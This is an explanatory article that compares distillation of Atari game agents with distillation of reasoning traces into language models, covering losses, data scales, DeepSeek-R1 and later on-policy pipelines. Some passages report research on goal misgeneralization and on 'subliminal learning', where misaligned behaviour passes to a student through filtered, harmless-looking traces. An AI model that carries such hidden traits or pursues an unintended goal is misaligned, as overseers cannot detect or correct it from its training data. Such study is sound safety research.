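# How Distilling Game-Playing Agents Differs from Distilling Reasoning Traces into Language Models

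## Two ways of training a student on a reinforcement-learned teacher

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink large classifiers into small ones. In 2015 researchers applied it to teachers that had learned to play video games by reinforcement learning, and since 2025 developers have used a similar procedure to train students to reason in writing before answering, as a teacher language model does. Both procedures are called distillation and use mostly the same formula, but they differ in the weights the student starts from, what it copies, the range of tasks, and whether it has to act in an environment that reacts to it. Experiments on game agents have examined how well distilled students withstand disturbance and what goals they pursue. Whether the findings hold for language models depends on how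 much the four differences matter.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For an agent playing a video game, the situation is what the screen shows and the actions are joystick moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and an action is choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A trajectory is the sequence of situations an agent encounters and actions it takes while following its policy.

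Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment or a grading program returns a number called the reward (points in a game, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and training makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. Nobody has to specify the right action. In distillation, a teacher that has already found good behaviour supplies a target for every situation in the training data, and the student learns to reproduce it.

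To measure how far a student is from its teacher, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If q(a) is the teacher's probability for action a and π(a) is the student's, then

KL(q‖π) = Σₐ q(a) · log [ q(a) / π(a) ].

The sum is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the student assigns low probability to actions that are likely under the teacher. If the teacher splits probability 90 to 10 between two actions and the student splits it 50 to 50, the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms). Swapping the roles gives KL(π‖q), which is about 0.51. The measure is asymmetric, and some newer training recipes for language models use the reverse direction.

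### Policy distillation: Atari agents in 2015

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) used a set of deep Q-networks (DQNs) as teachers. Google DeepMind had already reached superhuman scores on many Atari games with this kind of agent. A DQN receives a short run of screen images and outputs a number, called a Q-value, for each available action (at most eighteen). The Q-value estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible from then on. This total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ slightly below 1, so later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

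The procedure started with a DQN that had finished learning one game. The researchers froze its weights and had it play, taking its preferred action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise to vary the games. A buffer stored the screen images and the teacher's Q-values for every action, holding up to ten hours of play, or 540,000 decisions. An untrained network then learned from the buffer, receiving 10,000 small training updates after each new hour of teacher play. By the end it had drawn on 500 hours of play, less than half of what each teacher had needed to learn its game.

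During all this the student never touched the controls and never saw a reward. Every trajectory came from the teacher, which makes this off-policy distillation. (DAgger, an older imitation method, lets the student generate some of the trajectories.)

It is less obvious what exactly the student should imitate. A DQN outputs estimates of future reward, and these are not probabilities. Rusu and colleagues tried three losses:

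- Best action only. The target is the one action a* with the highest Q-value, and the loss is −log π(a*).
- Squared error. The student outputs Q-values of its own, and the loss is the sum over actions of the squared gap between its values and the teacher's.
- KL divergence. A softmax function turns the teacher's Q-values into probabilities, q(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ), and the loss is KL(q‖π). The temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best action.

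Suppose the teacher's Q-values for three actions are 1.02, 1.00 and 0.90. A student that overestimates all three by 0.5 has a total squared error of 0.75 but still picks the teacher's top action, because the order has not changed. A student that swaps the top two values picks the wrong action, yet its total squared error is only 0.0008. Squared-error loss therefore heavily penalizes errors in the overall level of the values, which don't affect play, and barely penalizes errors in the small gaps that determine the move. Such gaps are common in Atari games, where the agent makes fifteen moves a second and a single move rarely changes the final score by much.

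The best-action loss has the opposite fault. It treats the action valued at 1.02 as right and the one valued at 1.00 as wrong, so if the teacher's slight preference is an accident of its training, the student still learns it as a rule.

The KL loss falls between them, provided the temperature is low. At τ = 1 the three actions get probabilities of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, which give the student almost no guidance. At τ = 0.01 they get 0.88, 0.12 and practically zero, which shows that the first action is clearly best, the second is a reasonable alternative and the third should be avoided. A student that swaps the first two probabilities then has a loss of about 1.5. In ordinary classification, people raise the temperature to soften a teacher's overconfident predictions. Rusu and colleagues had to lower it here, and chose 0.01 after trying 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

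They compared the losses on four games, using students of the same size and design as the teachers. To keep students from scoring well by repeating memorized sequences of moves, they started each test game from a position that a professional human player had reached. On Breakout the squared-error student scored 33.9% of its teacher's score, the best-action student 77.6% and the KL student 94.7%. On Q*bert all three beat the teacher, with 122.2%, 147.6% and 155.0% of its score. The differences on Freeway and Pong were small, but the order was the same on all four games. The researchers chose the temperature on these same games, which gives the KL loss some advantage, but that hardly accounts for the wide gap between squared error and KL on Breakout.

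With the loss settled, the team shrank the student. The teacher had 1,693,362 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Over ten games (averaged with the geometric mean, since the games score on different scales) the results were:

| Student's parameters | Share of the teacher's size | Average score relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 427,874 | about 25% | 108.3% |
| 113,346 | about 7% | 101.7% |
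| 61,954 | about 4% | 83.9% |

The quarter-size student beat its teacher on eight of the ten games and fell short on Beamrider and Space Invaders. A small DQN trained by reinforcement learning from the start does considerably worse than a large one, but the student's results show that playing the games well doesn't require a large network. Rusu and colleagues conjecture that Q-learning passes through a long series of provisional policies and the network needs room for all of them, while the final policy, which is all the student has to learn, fits in a much smaller network.

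The same method can also merge several teachers into one student. The researchers gave the student one shared body with a separate set of output layers for each game, and told it which game it was playing. On three games, the merged KL student reached 116.9% of its teachers' scores, while a network of the same design trained on the three games together by reinforcement learning reached 83.5%. For ten games, they built a student four times the size of a single teacher and trained it on 34,000 hours of play. It reached 89.3% overall, with 154.7% on Seaquest and 132.9% on Q*bert, but only 55.2% on Beamrider and 31.8% on Space Invaders. The quarter-size student had also fallen short on Beamrider and Space Invaders, which suggests that their policies are harder to fit into a network of limited capacity. In preliminary runs, a DQN trained on all ten games at once did no better than chance on most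 of them.

In the same month, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov proposed a closely related method, Actor-Mimic, which trained one network to match the action probabilities of several expert Atari networks. They then used the trained network as the starting point for learning new games.

### Trace distillation: DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and six smaller models that had learned to do the same from R1's training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how all seven were trained. DeepSeek has since changed its method, and the paper's scores date from early 2025, but much later work used the procedure as a template.

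DeepSeek began with reinforcement learning. It took a model pretrained to predict text from the web and books, gave it questions with checkable answers, and had it write sixteen attempts at each. A program scored every attempt for correctness and format. Training then raised the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowered that of the rest. Each attempt's weight was its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen attempts earn a 1 and twelve earn a 0, each success has a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

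One version of the experiment, R1-Zero, used only this training. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its traces grew longer and it began to check and revise its own steps.

According to the supplement of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the work, one reason not to train small models on human-written solutions is that such solutions often leave out the reflection and checking a model needs to learn. The traces of a reinforcement-learned teacher contain those steps because the teacher used them to reach its answers.

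R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a separate model to generate the distillation data. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning on it, and collected traces from the resulting checkpoint. The checkpoint generated several responses to each question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek checked correctness with rules where possible, and otherwise used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

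About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 others on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The full set held 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter code. They averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

Strictly speaking, the teacher was an earlier checkpoint rather than the finished R1. R1 was trained on the same 800,000 examples as the students, then went through a second round of reinforcement learning. People who describe models as "distilled from R1" usually leave this out. Because the students' data was complete before that last round, it could not pass on anything the round added to R1, including the effects of its training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

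The distillation used supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a pretrained model to predict the example texts token by token. The six students were open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each was trained on the data two or three times. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone, although it expected that adding some would raise their scores substantially. On AIME 2024, the smallest student solved 28.9% of the problems and the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%. R1 solved 79.8%, and GPT-4o, a leading model without this kind of training, solved 9.3%.

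DeepSeek tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model would have done as well without a teacher. It trained the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, directly by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test | Trained by reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
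| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Both models began from the same weights, so the gap comes from the training. But the comparison favored imitation over reinforcement learning, because the distilled model benefited from a search that a 671-billion-parameter model had already carried out. That search took far more computing than the 5,000 GPU hours spent preparing the data. The table supports only the claim that, at this size and budget, a model gained more from a stronger model's solutions than from looking for its own. *DeepSeek-R1* draws a similar conclusion, and adds that going beyond the existing frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

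Results on still smaller models also favor distillation, though the evidence is noisy. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no real gain on AIME, and the models' answers grew longer and became repetitive. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of that model. The distilled student of the same size, built on a newer generation of the model, reached 55.5%.

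Rusu and colleagues found something similar on Atari, where small networks that did poorly when learning a policy by reinforcement could do well when trained to copy one. The reasons may differ. A small DQN may lack the capacity for the intermediate stages of Q-learning, whereas a small language model may write too few correct solutions for reinforcement learning to work.

### The same loss in one notation

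Write s for a situation, a for an action, q(a | s) for the target probabilities that the teacher supplies, and π(a | s) for the student's probabilities. Both procedures then minimize

L = average over recorded situations s of [ −Σₐ q(a | s) · log π(a | s) ].

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write it as the sum of the entropy of q and KL(q‖π). The entropy measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. It does not depend on the student, so minimizing the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence.

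For the Atari student, s is a short run of screen images, a is one of up to eighteen joystick actions, and q is the softmax of the teacher's Q-values at temperature 0.01. For the language model's student, s is the question plus the trace so far, a is the next token, and q puts probability 1 on the token the teacher wrote. All other terms are then zero, leaving −log π(written token | s). Summing this over the tokens of a trace gives the standard supervised fine-tuning loss.

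Leaving the filter aside, trace distillation aims at the same optimum as the KL loss, but with a noisier signal, because each written token is a random draw from the teacher's policy. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher would continue with "so" 70% of the time and with "wait" 30% of the time. The best-action loss, which did worse than KL on every Atari game in the comparison, also gives the student a single target at each step, but here that target would always be "so". Sampled traces contain "wait" in three cases out of ten, and the loss averaged over many such cases equals the cross-entropy against the full 70–30 split. The averaging depends on the student treating similar situations alike, since a prefix of several thousand tokens almost never occurs twice.

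The filter for correct answers changes the target in a way that has no counterpart in the Atari procedure. Let c(s) be the probability that the teacher, carrying on from s, produces a response that survives the filter, and let c(s, a) be the same probability once it has written a. By Bayes' rule, the surviving traces follow the policy

q_kept(a | s) = q(a | s) · c(s, a) / c(s).

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens equal probability, and one leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other 30%. If only traces with correct answers are kept, the two tokens appear in the student's training data in the ratio 75 to 25. The student therefore imitates a policy somewhat better than the teacher's, because it favours tokens that tend to lead to correct answers. Rusu and colleagues recorded the teacher's good and bad games without filtering them in this way.

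The two literatures are worth comparing because their losses have the same form. Nearly all their differences lie in what the formula leaves unspecified: the weights π starts from, what an action is, which situations the loss is averaged over, and what happens when the student begins to produce situations of its own.

### How the pipelines of 2026 differ

Trace distillation is still widely used. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, lists it as one of three common recipes for open reasoning models, with data sets of about 10,000 to more than a million examples. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) use the term canonical distillation for sampling answers from the final teacher, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning the student on them. They test whether one can skip the sampling and reuse the attempts that the teacher wrote during its reinforcement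 learning. Plain fine-tuning on those attempts produced weaker students, probably because many came from early versions of the teacher that lacked its later behaviour. With careful selection and a further training stage that contrasts correct attempts with incorrect ones, the students did about as well on average as canonically distilled students.

The largest change has been in how developers build their leading models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced its previous mixed reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the trajectories and the teachers score each step. DeepSeek first trains specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. More than ten of them then serve as teachers for a single student. The loss is a weighted sum over the teachers i, Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π‖qᵢ). The student's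 distribution, π, now comes first, so the penalty falls on tokens that are probable under the student but improbable under the teacher. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Estimating it from the sampled token alone takes less computation, but made the gradients noisy and often made training unstable.

Other developers have adopted similar methods. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds distillation from several teachers to its reinforcement-learning stages, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging one expert for agentic work and one for alignment into a single model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 also merge specialists into one student.

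These pipelines resemble the ten-game Atari student more than R1's students in two ways. They combine several specialists into one network, and at least DeepSeek's compares the full distributions of teacher and student, whereas R1's students had only the tokens the teacher wrote. They differ from both in that their students learn from trajectories they generate themselves. "Distillation" in a report on a language model can therefore mean quite different things depending on the report's year, and a finding about fine-tuning on fixed traces may not apply to a model from late 2026.

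### Four differences and two kinds of lesson

Research on game agents offers lessons about robustness and goals that would be useful for language models. Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs are perturbed or chosen by an adversary, and distilled game agents sometimes generalize better than their teachers. Reinforcement learning can also cause goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. A student that copies such an agent's moves may or may not also copy its goal.

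| | Policy distillation, game agents | Trace distillation, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on a large body of text |
| What the student copies | Preferences among a few actions | Written reasoning and answers, token by token |
| Range of tasks | One game, or a fixed handful | Mathematics, code, science, writing, open-ended requests |
| Acting in an environment | Always: each move changes the next screen | Rarely in R1's data, which is mostly one question and one response; constantly for agents that use tools |
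| Lesson at stake: robustness | Does the student withstand altered screens and hostile opponents as well as its teacher? | Does it withstand misleading or hostile prompts as well as its teacher? |
| Lesson at stake: goal pursuit | Does the student pursue the teacher's goal, even a mistaken one? | Does it take over the teacher's aims, or only its way of reasoning? |

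## Starting from random weights or from a pretrained model

The Atari student of 2015 started with random weights, so its first actions bore no relation to what was on the screen. R1's students started as Qwen and Llama models that could already write English, do algebra and complete computer programs. These abilities and the habits that come with them are a language model's pretrained prior. Because of this prior, the same loss has quite different effects in the two procedures.

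A game student has to learn everything from the teacher's recordings. It must learn to recognise which patches of pixels are a ball, a paddle or an enemy. It must learn something about dynamics, because a single image of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving. It must also learn what the teacher does in each situation, and the loss contains a target only for this. The student learns perception and dynamics because it cannot predict the teacher's moves without them, and the loss does not reward learning anything that makes no difference to those moves.

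A pretrained student already has the counterparts of all this. It has the vocabulary, can continue a line of algebra, and was trained on many worked solutions. The traces must at least change which continuations it produces, but researchers disagree about whether the traces do more.

### How much data each student needs

Rusu and colleagues trained each single-game student on 500 hours of play, or 27 million decisions. Ten years later, in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

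To choose the thousand examples, they collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked from the remaining 24,496 to cover 50 subject areas and favour long traces. Training on these examples raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Accuracy reached 56.7% when they also made the model reason for longer by appending the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

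*Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reports an average of 9,109 tokens per s1 example, so the whole set contains roughly nine million tokens.

| | Atari student | s1 | R1's 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 500 hours of play | 1,000 traces | about 800,000 traces and answers |
| Decisions or tokens | 27 million | about 9 million | 4.3 billion |
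| Student's parameters | 1.7 million | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Decisions or tokens per million parameters | 16 million | about 280 | about 130,000 |

The game student learned from only about three times as many individual choices (game actions or tokens) as s1, but more than 50,000 times as many per network parameter. The count is rough, since neighbouring screens hardly differ and many tokens are easy to predict, but correcting for this would not close the gap. Nine million fine-tuning tokens could not have taught a network of s1's size to write English, let alone solve competition problems, so most of what s1 can do must come from its pretraining.

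A student may be able to benefit from more than a thousand examples. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on the full pool of 59,000 and got 53.3% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for the selected thousand and 36.7% for a random thousand. But the test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the full pool, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit from more data. R1's student of the same size scored 72.6%, though it had a different teacher.

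Later work mostly found that more data helps. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) tested the "Less is More" hypothesis, which it traces to s1 and to LIMO, another small curated set from the same year. Performance kept improving as the number of good questions and traces grew, even when the researchers picked them at random. The paper also warns that small curated sets may not generalize well to reasoning problems in other fields. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter base model needed 400,000 prompts to reach 60% on AIME 2024. Its score rose logarithmically with the amount of data, and the lab estimated that 70% would take about two million prompts.

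The student matters as well. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) studied small models fine-tuned on s1's questions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces, repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that a student already distilled from R1 stopped improving after about 1,000 further samples. A small training set seems to help most when the student is large and its pretraining has covered the subject. Progress continues beyond a small set, but each percentage point takes much more data.

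### Teaching a skill or eliciting one

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the model saw large amounts of reasoning during pretraining, so it already has the ability to reason and fine-tuning "just activates" it. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the thousand traces reach the correct answer, which fits this explanation well. Those errors should hurt a student that relied on the traces for its mathematics, but need not hurt one that mainly learned from them to work at length and check its steps.

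If distillation only makes a student choose more often a solution it could already find, the undistilled model should catch up when both are given many attempts. This can be tested with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared R1's 7-billion-parameter student with the Qwen model it started from. The student stayed clearly ahead at every k tested, which suggests that it had learned to find solutions it could not find before. A version of the same Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning did not exceed the starting model's limits in this way.

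R1's traces contain both a style of reasoning and a good deal of mathematics, and the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tried to separate the two with a student that was meant to learn the reasoning pattern without new knowledge. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but it gained nothing when allowed many attempts per problem. R1's ordinary student of the same size solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, against 56.7% for the base model. The difference is only four problems out of thirty, and since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 256 attempts leave some room for lucky guesses. Still, it is plausible that style alone makes a student more reliable, while new knowledge lets it solve more problems.

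Thinking Machines Lab produced a striking case of elicitation. It trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to transfer the result to a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. The lab then repeated the distillation with a single prompt, a calculus exercise about a limit. After 20 steps and 5,120 attempts at this exercise, the student roughly matched the teacher on AIME. Because one calculus exercise can't teach number theory or geometry, the base model must already have contained the mathematical knowledge, and the student learned a general approach to solving problems.

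How much a student learns from reasoning traces, and how much the traces only elicit abilities it already has, therefore depends on the teacher and the student. When the teacher was trained from the student's own base model, nearly all of the gain can be elicitation. When the teacher is a far larger model and there are hundreds of thousands of traces, some of the gain is new learning. A game-playing student that starts from random weights has no abilities to elicit, so all of its gain is learned.

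### Why a stronger teacher can fail

If distillation works largely by shifting the student among continuations it already finds likely, the fit between student and teacher should matter as much as the teacher's skill. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied why some strong teachers do not improve a student at all in on-policy distillation. They measured fit with an overlap ratio. At each step of a trace the student had written, they compared the k tokens the student considered most likely with the k tokens the teacher considered most likely. If k is 16 and 12 tokens are on both lists, the overlap at that step is 75%. The ratio is the average over all steps. They took a high ratio as a sign that the two models share what they call a thinking pattern.

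One experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model separately with two 4-billion-parameter teachers of about equal ability. The first teacher was a base model from the same family after reinforcement learning, and the second was the family's finished chat model with its reasoning mode turned off. The student scored higher with the first teacher, and its overlap with that teacher was higher from the start. Overlap with the chat model caught up later in training, but the student's scores with that teacher remained lower.

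Fit alone was not enough. Li and colleagues ran four more combinations with R1's students and with JustRL-1.5B, which is R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student after additional reinforcement learning.

| Student | Teacher | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5-billion student | JustRL-1.5B | Closes more than 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| R1's 1.5-billion student | R1's 7-billion student | No improvement |
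| JustRL-1.5B | R1's 1.5-billion student | Falls back almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1's 7-billion student | Falls back to about the same level |

JustRL-1.5B lost its gains from reinforcement learning even when the teacher was R1's 7-billion-parameter student, which scores slightly higher than it does. This happened because the loss function has no term for correct answers and only pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities. Both of R1's students had learned from the same 800,000 examples, and they apparently give almost the same probabilities on JustRL's traces despite their difference in size. Everything JustRL had gained by reinforcement learning was a deviation from those probabilities, so training removed it. A teacher helps when it has learned something that the student's own training did not contain. When Li and colleagues replaced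 R1's 7-billion-parameter student with a version of it that had gone through further reinforcement learning, the small student improved substantially.

In a successful run with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the overlap ratio rose from about 72% to above 91%, and the shared tokens carried 97% to 99% of the total probability in both models. The ratio hardly moved in the failing run. Training on the shared tokens alone gave nearly the full benefit, while training only on tokens that appeared on just one list helped much less. So on-policy distillation mostly redistributes probability among a few tokens to which the student already gives high probability.

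This kind of training could not start from random weights, because a language model needs pretraining before its own attempts are worth scoring. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two unrelated lists of 16 tokens share on average 0.016% of their entries. An untrained student would also write gibberish, for which the teacher's probabilities provide little useful guidance. An untrained Atari player, however, has at most eighteen actions to choose from, and even its random moves lead to real game screens, where the teacher's preferences still make sense.

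A poor fit can be improved. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 responses written by the chat model that had taught it badly, then continued with on-policy distillation. This worked clearly better than on-policy distillation alone. However, the gain may have come from extra training rather than better fit, since the control model never saw the 200,000 responses. The experiments also cover only mathematics and fairly small models, and the teacher's signal becomes less reliable in long outputs. *Hint Tuning* still provides some support for the importance of fit, because it found that traces a model had written itself were better training data for it than traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

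### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When the teacher and student start from the same pretrained model, distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning. The same happened with other animals and with trees. Misaligned behaviour also passed through reasoning traces, even after the researchers kept only traces with correct answers and harmless content.

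The transfer generally failed between different models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The signal therefore seems to lie in patterns specific to one set of weights, not in any meaning a reader could find in the numbers.

A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's special training change them by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared gap between its output and the teacher's. That step is

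η · JᵀJΔ,

and its inner product with the teacher's change is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Take a model with two weights and one output, where J = (1, 1) and the teacher's change is (3, −1). This change shifts the output by 2, so the student's step is proportional to (2, 2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the inner product of (3, −1) and (2, 2) is 6 − 2 = 4, so on balance the student moves towards the teacher without training on any data about the trait.

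*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes explicit that the proof requires the teacher and student to have the same J. If the student starts from different weights, its step depends on a different matrix, and the gap it is trained to close also includes every unrelated difference between the two networks. The inner product can then have either sign. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that even with shared starting weights, the guarantee covers only the first step, while real distillation takes many steps and J changes along the way.

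Researchers disagree about how often the effect occurs in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it depended heavily on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. Before this training, the rate was 8.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect from full fine-tuning in three models.

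Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then did produce subliminal learning with full fine-tuning, in the small model Pythia-160M. They also found some transfer without shared starting weights, even between model families. But when students learned from the numbers themselves, transfer was much stronger if the teacher and student were the same model. In that case, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and among those the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities on its own text, teachers from the same model had no consistent advantage. The gradient argument therefore explains the strongest cases, but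 something else must contribute to the others.

A fresh game student normally lacks this channel. Its initial random weights are unrelated to its teacher's, and a student smaller than its teacher could not share them at all. It also has had no pretraining, which may matter separately. Tang and colleagues tested students from various points in pretraining. Those taken after 2,000 of 143,000 steps acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, even with access to the teachers' probabilities. Students became able to pick up the preference between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

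A game-playing student could pick up traits that don't show in its training data if an engineer gave it the same random weights that the teacher started with. Cloud and colleagues gave student and teacher the same starting weights in an experiment with small image classifiers. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes. A game-playing student can learn any habit that does show in the teacher's play directly from the recordings.

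Among language models, R1's students were also not much exposed to this transfer, because R1 was trained from DeepSeek's own pretrained model and the students from Qwen and Llama models. A developer who trains several specialists from one pretrained model and merges them into another copy of it fully meets the condition of a shared starting point. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that transfer was stronger for a capability the student already had, so here too distillation may partly amplify existing abilities.

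### What a fresh student leaves behind

Two students can behave alike and still differ internally. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a teacher model on the English alone. Then they trained two students, the bilingual model and one with random weights, to match the teacher's output probabilities on both languages. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly, so neither showed any command of Korean.

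The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The student that started from a bilingual model recovered the language quickly, because distillation had suppressed its Korean without removing it. The student that started from random weights had never learned Korean, and it picked up the language about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen any. The same happened in a second experiment that used multiplication and division instead of Korean.

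Lee and colleagues turned this into a method for removing dangerous knowledge. A developer first suppresses the knowledge with ordinary fine-tuning, which is easy to undo, and then distils the suppressed model into a damaged copy of itself. The copy's weights are

(1 − α) · θ_suppressed + αβ · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original). The larger α was, the longer the student took to regain the teacher's useful abilities and the better it resisted relearning. For the bilingual model the trade-off was roughly a straight line. The starting point is thus a matter of degree, and each bit of the prior that a developer keeps saves computing and preserves some of what the prior contained.

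Full removal takes a lot of computing: at its strongest setting, the method used 60% to 80% of what retraining from scratch on filtered data would need. On Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model, Lee and colleagues had only enough computing for mild damage and a distillation set equal to 0.015% of the pretraining data. The model became harder to retrain on hazardous biology and computer security, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by almost five points.

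An Atari student always starts from random weights, so it doesn't pick up anything its teacher learned but never expressed in its outputs. A language model fine-tuned on reasoning traces starts from pretrained weights and keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, including things that its teacher never learned and that the traces don't cover.

### Game agents that start from language

In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) trained game-playing agents that started from a language model's weights. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from recorded play without acting. Unlike in policy distillation, the recordings include rewards and need not come from a fully trained expert. The network, a Decision Transformer, reads a trajectory as a sequence of desired scores, situations and actions, and predicts the next action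 much as a language model predicts the next word. They compared random starting weights with weights from GPT-2 and from a very small model that they had pretrained on Wikipedia articles.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, the average score over nine data sets was 74.7 when training started from random weights, 78.3 from the Wikipedia model and 80.1 from GPT-2. The pretrained networks were also slightly ahead on four Atari games. On Breakout, the Wikipedia model scored 280 and the randomly initialized network scored 268, with a spread of 64 between runs. The clearest gain was in training time, which fell from about three hours with random weights to between 36 and 48 minutes with the Wikipedia model.

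Some of this advantage may not come from pretraining, because Reid and colleagues timed their own code against the Decision Transformer's original code and gave the pretrained networks extra training objectives that tied the game data to language. It is still interesting that pretraining helped, because Wikipedia contains nothing about the joint angles of a simulated robot, so the language model cannot have supplied perception or behaviour. It presumably supplied a general ability to relate the items in a sequence to one another.

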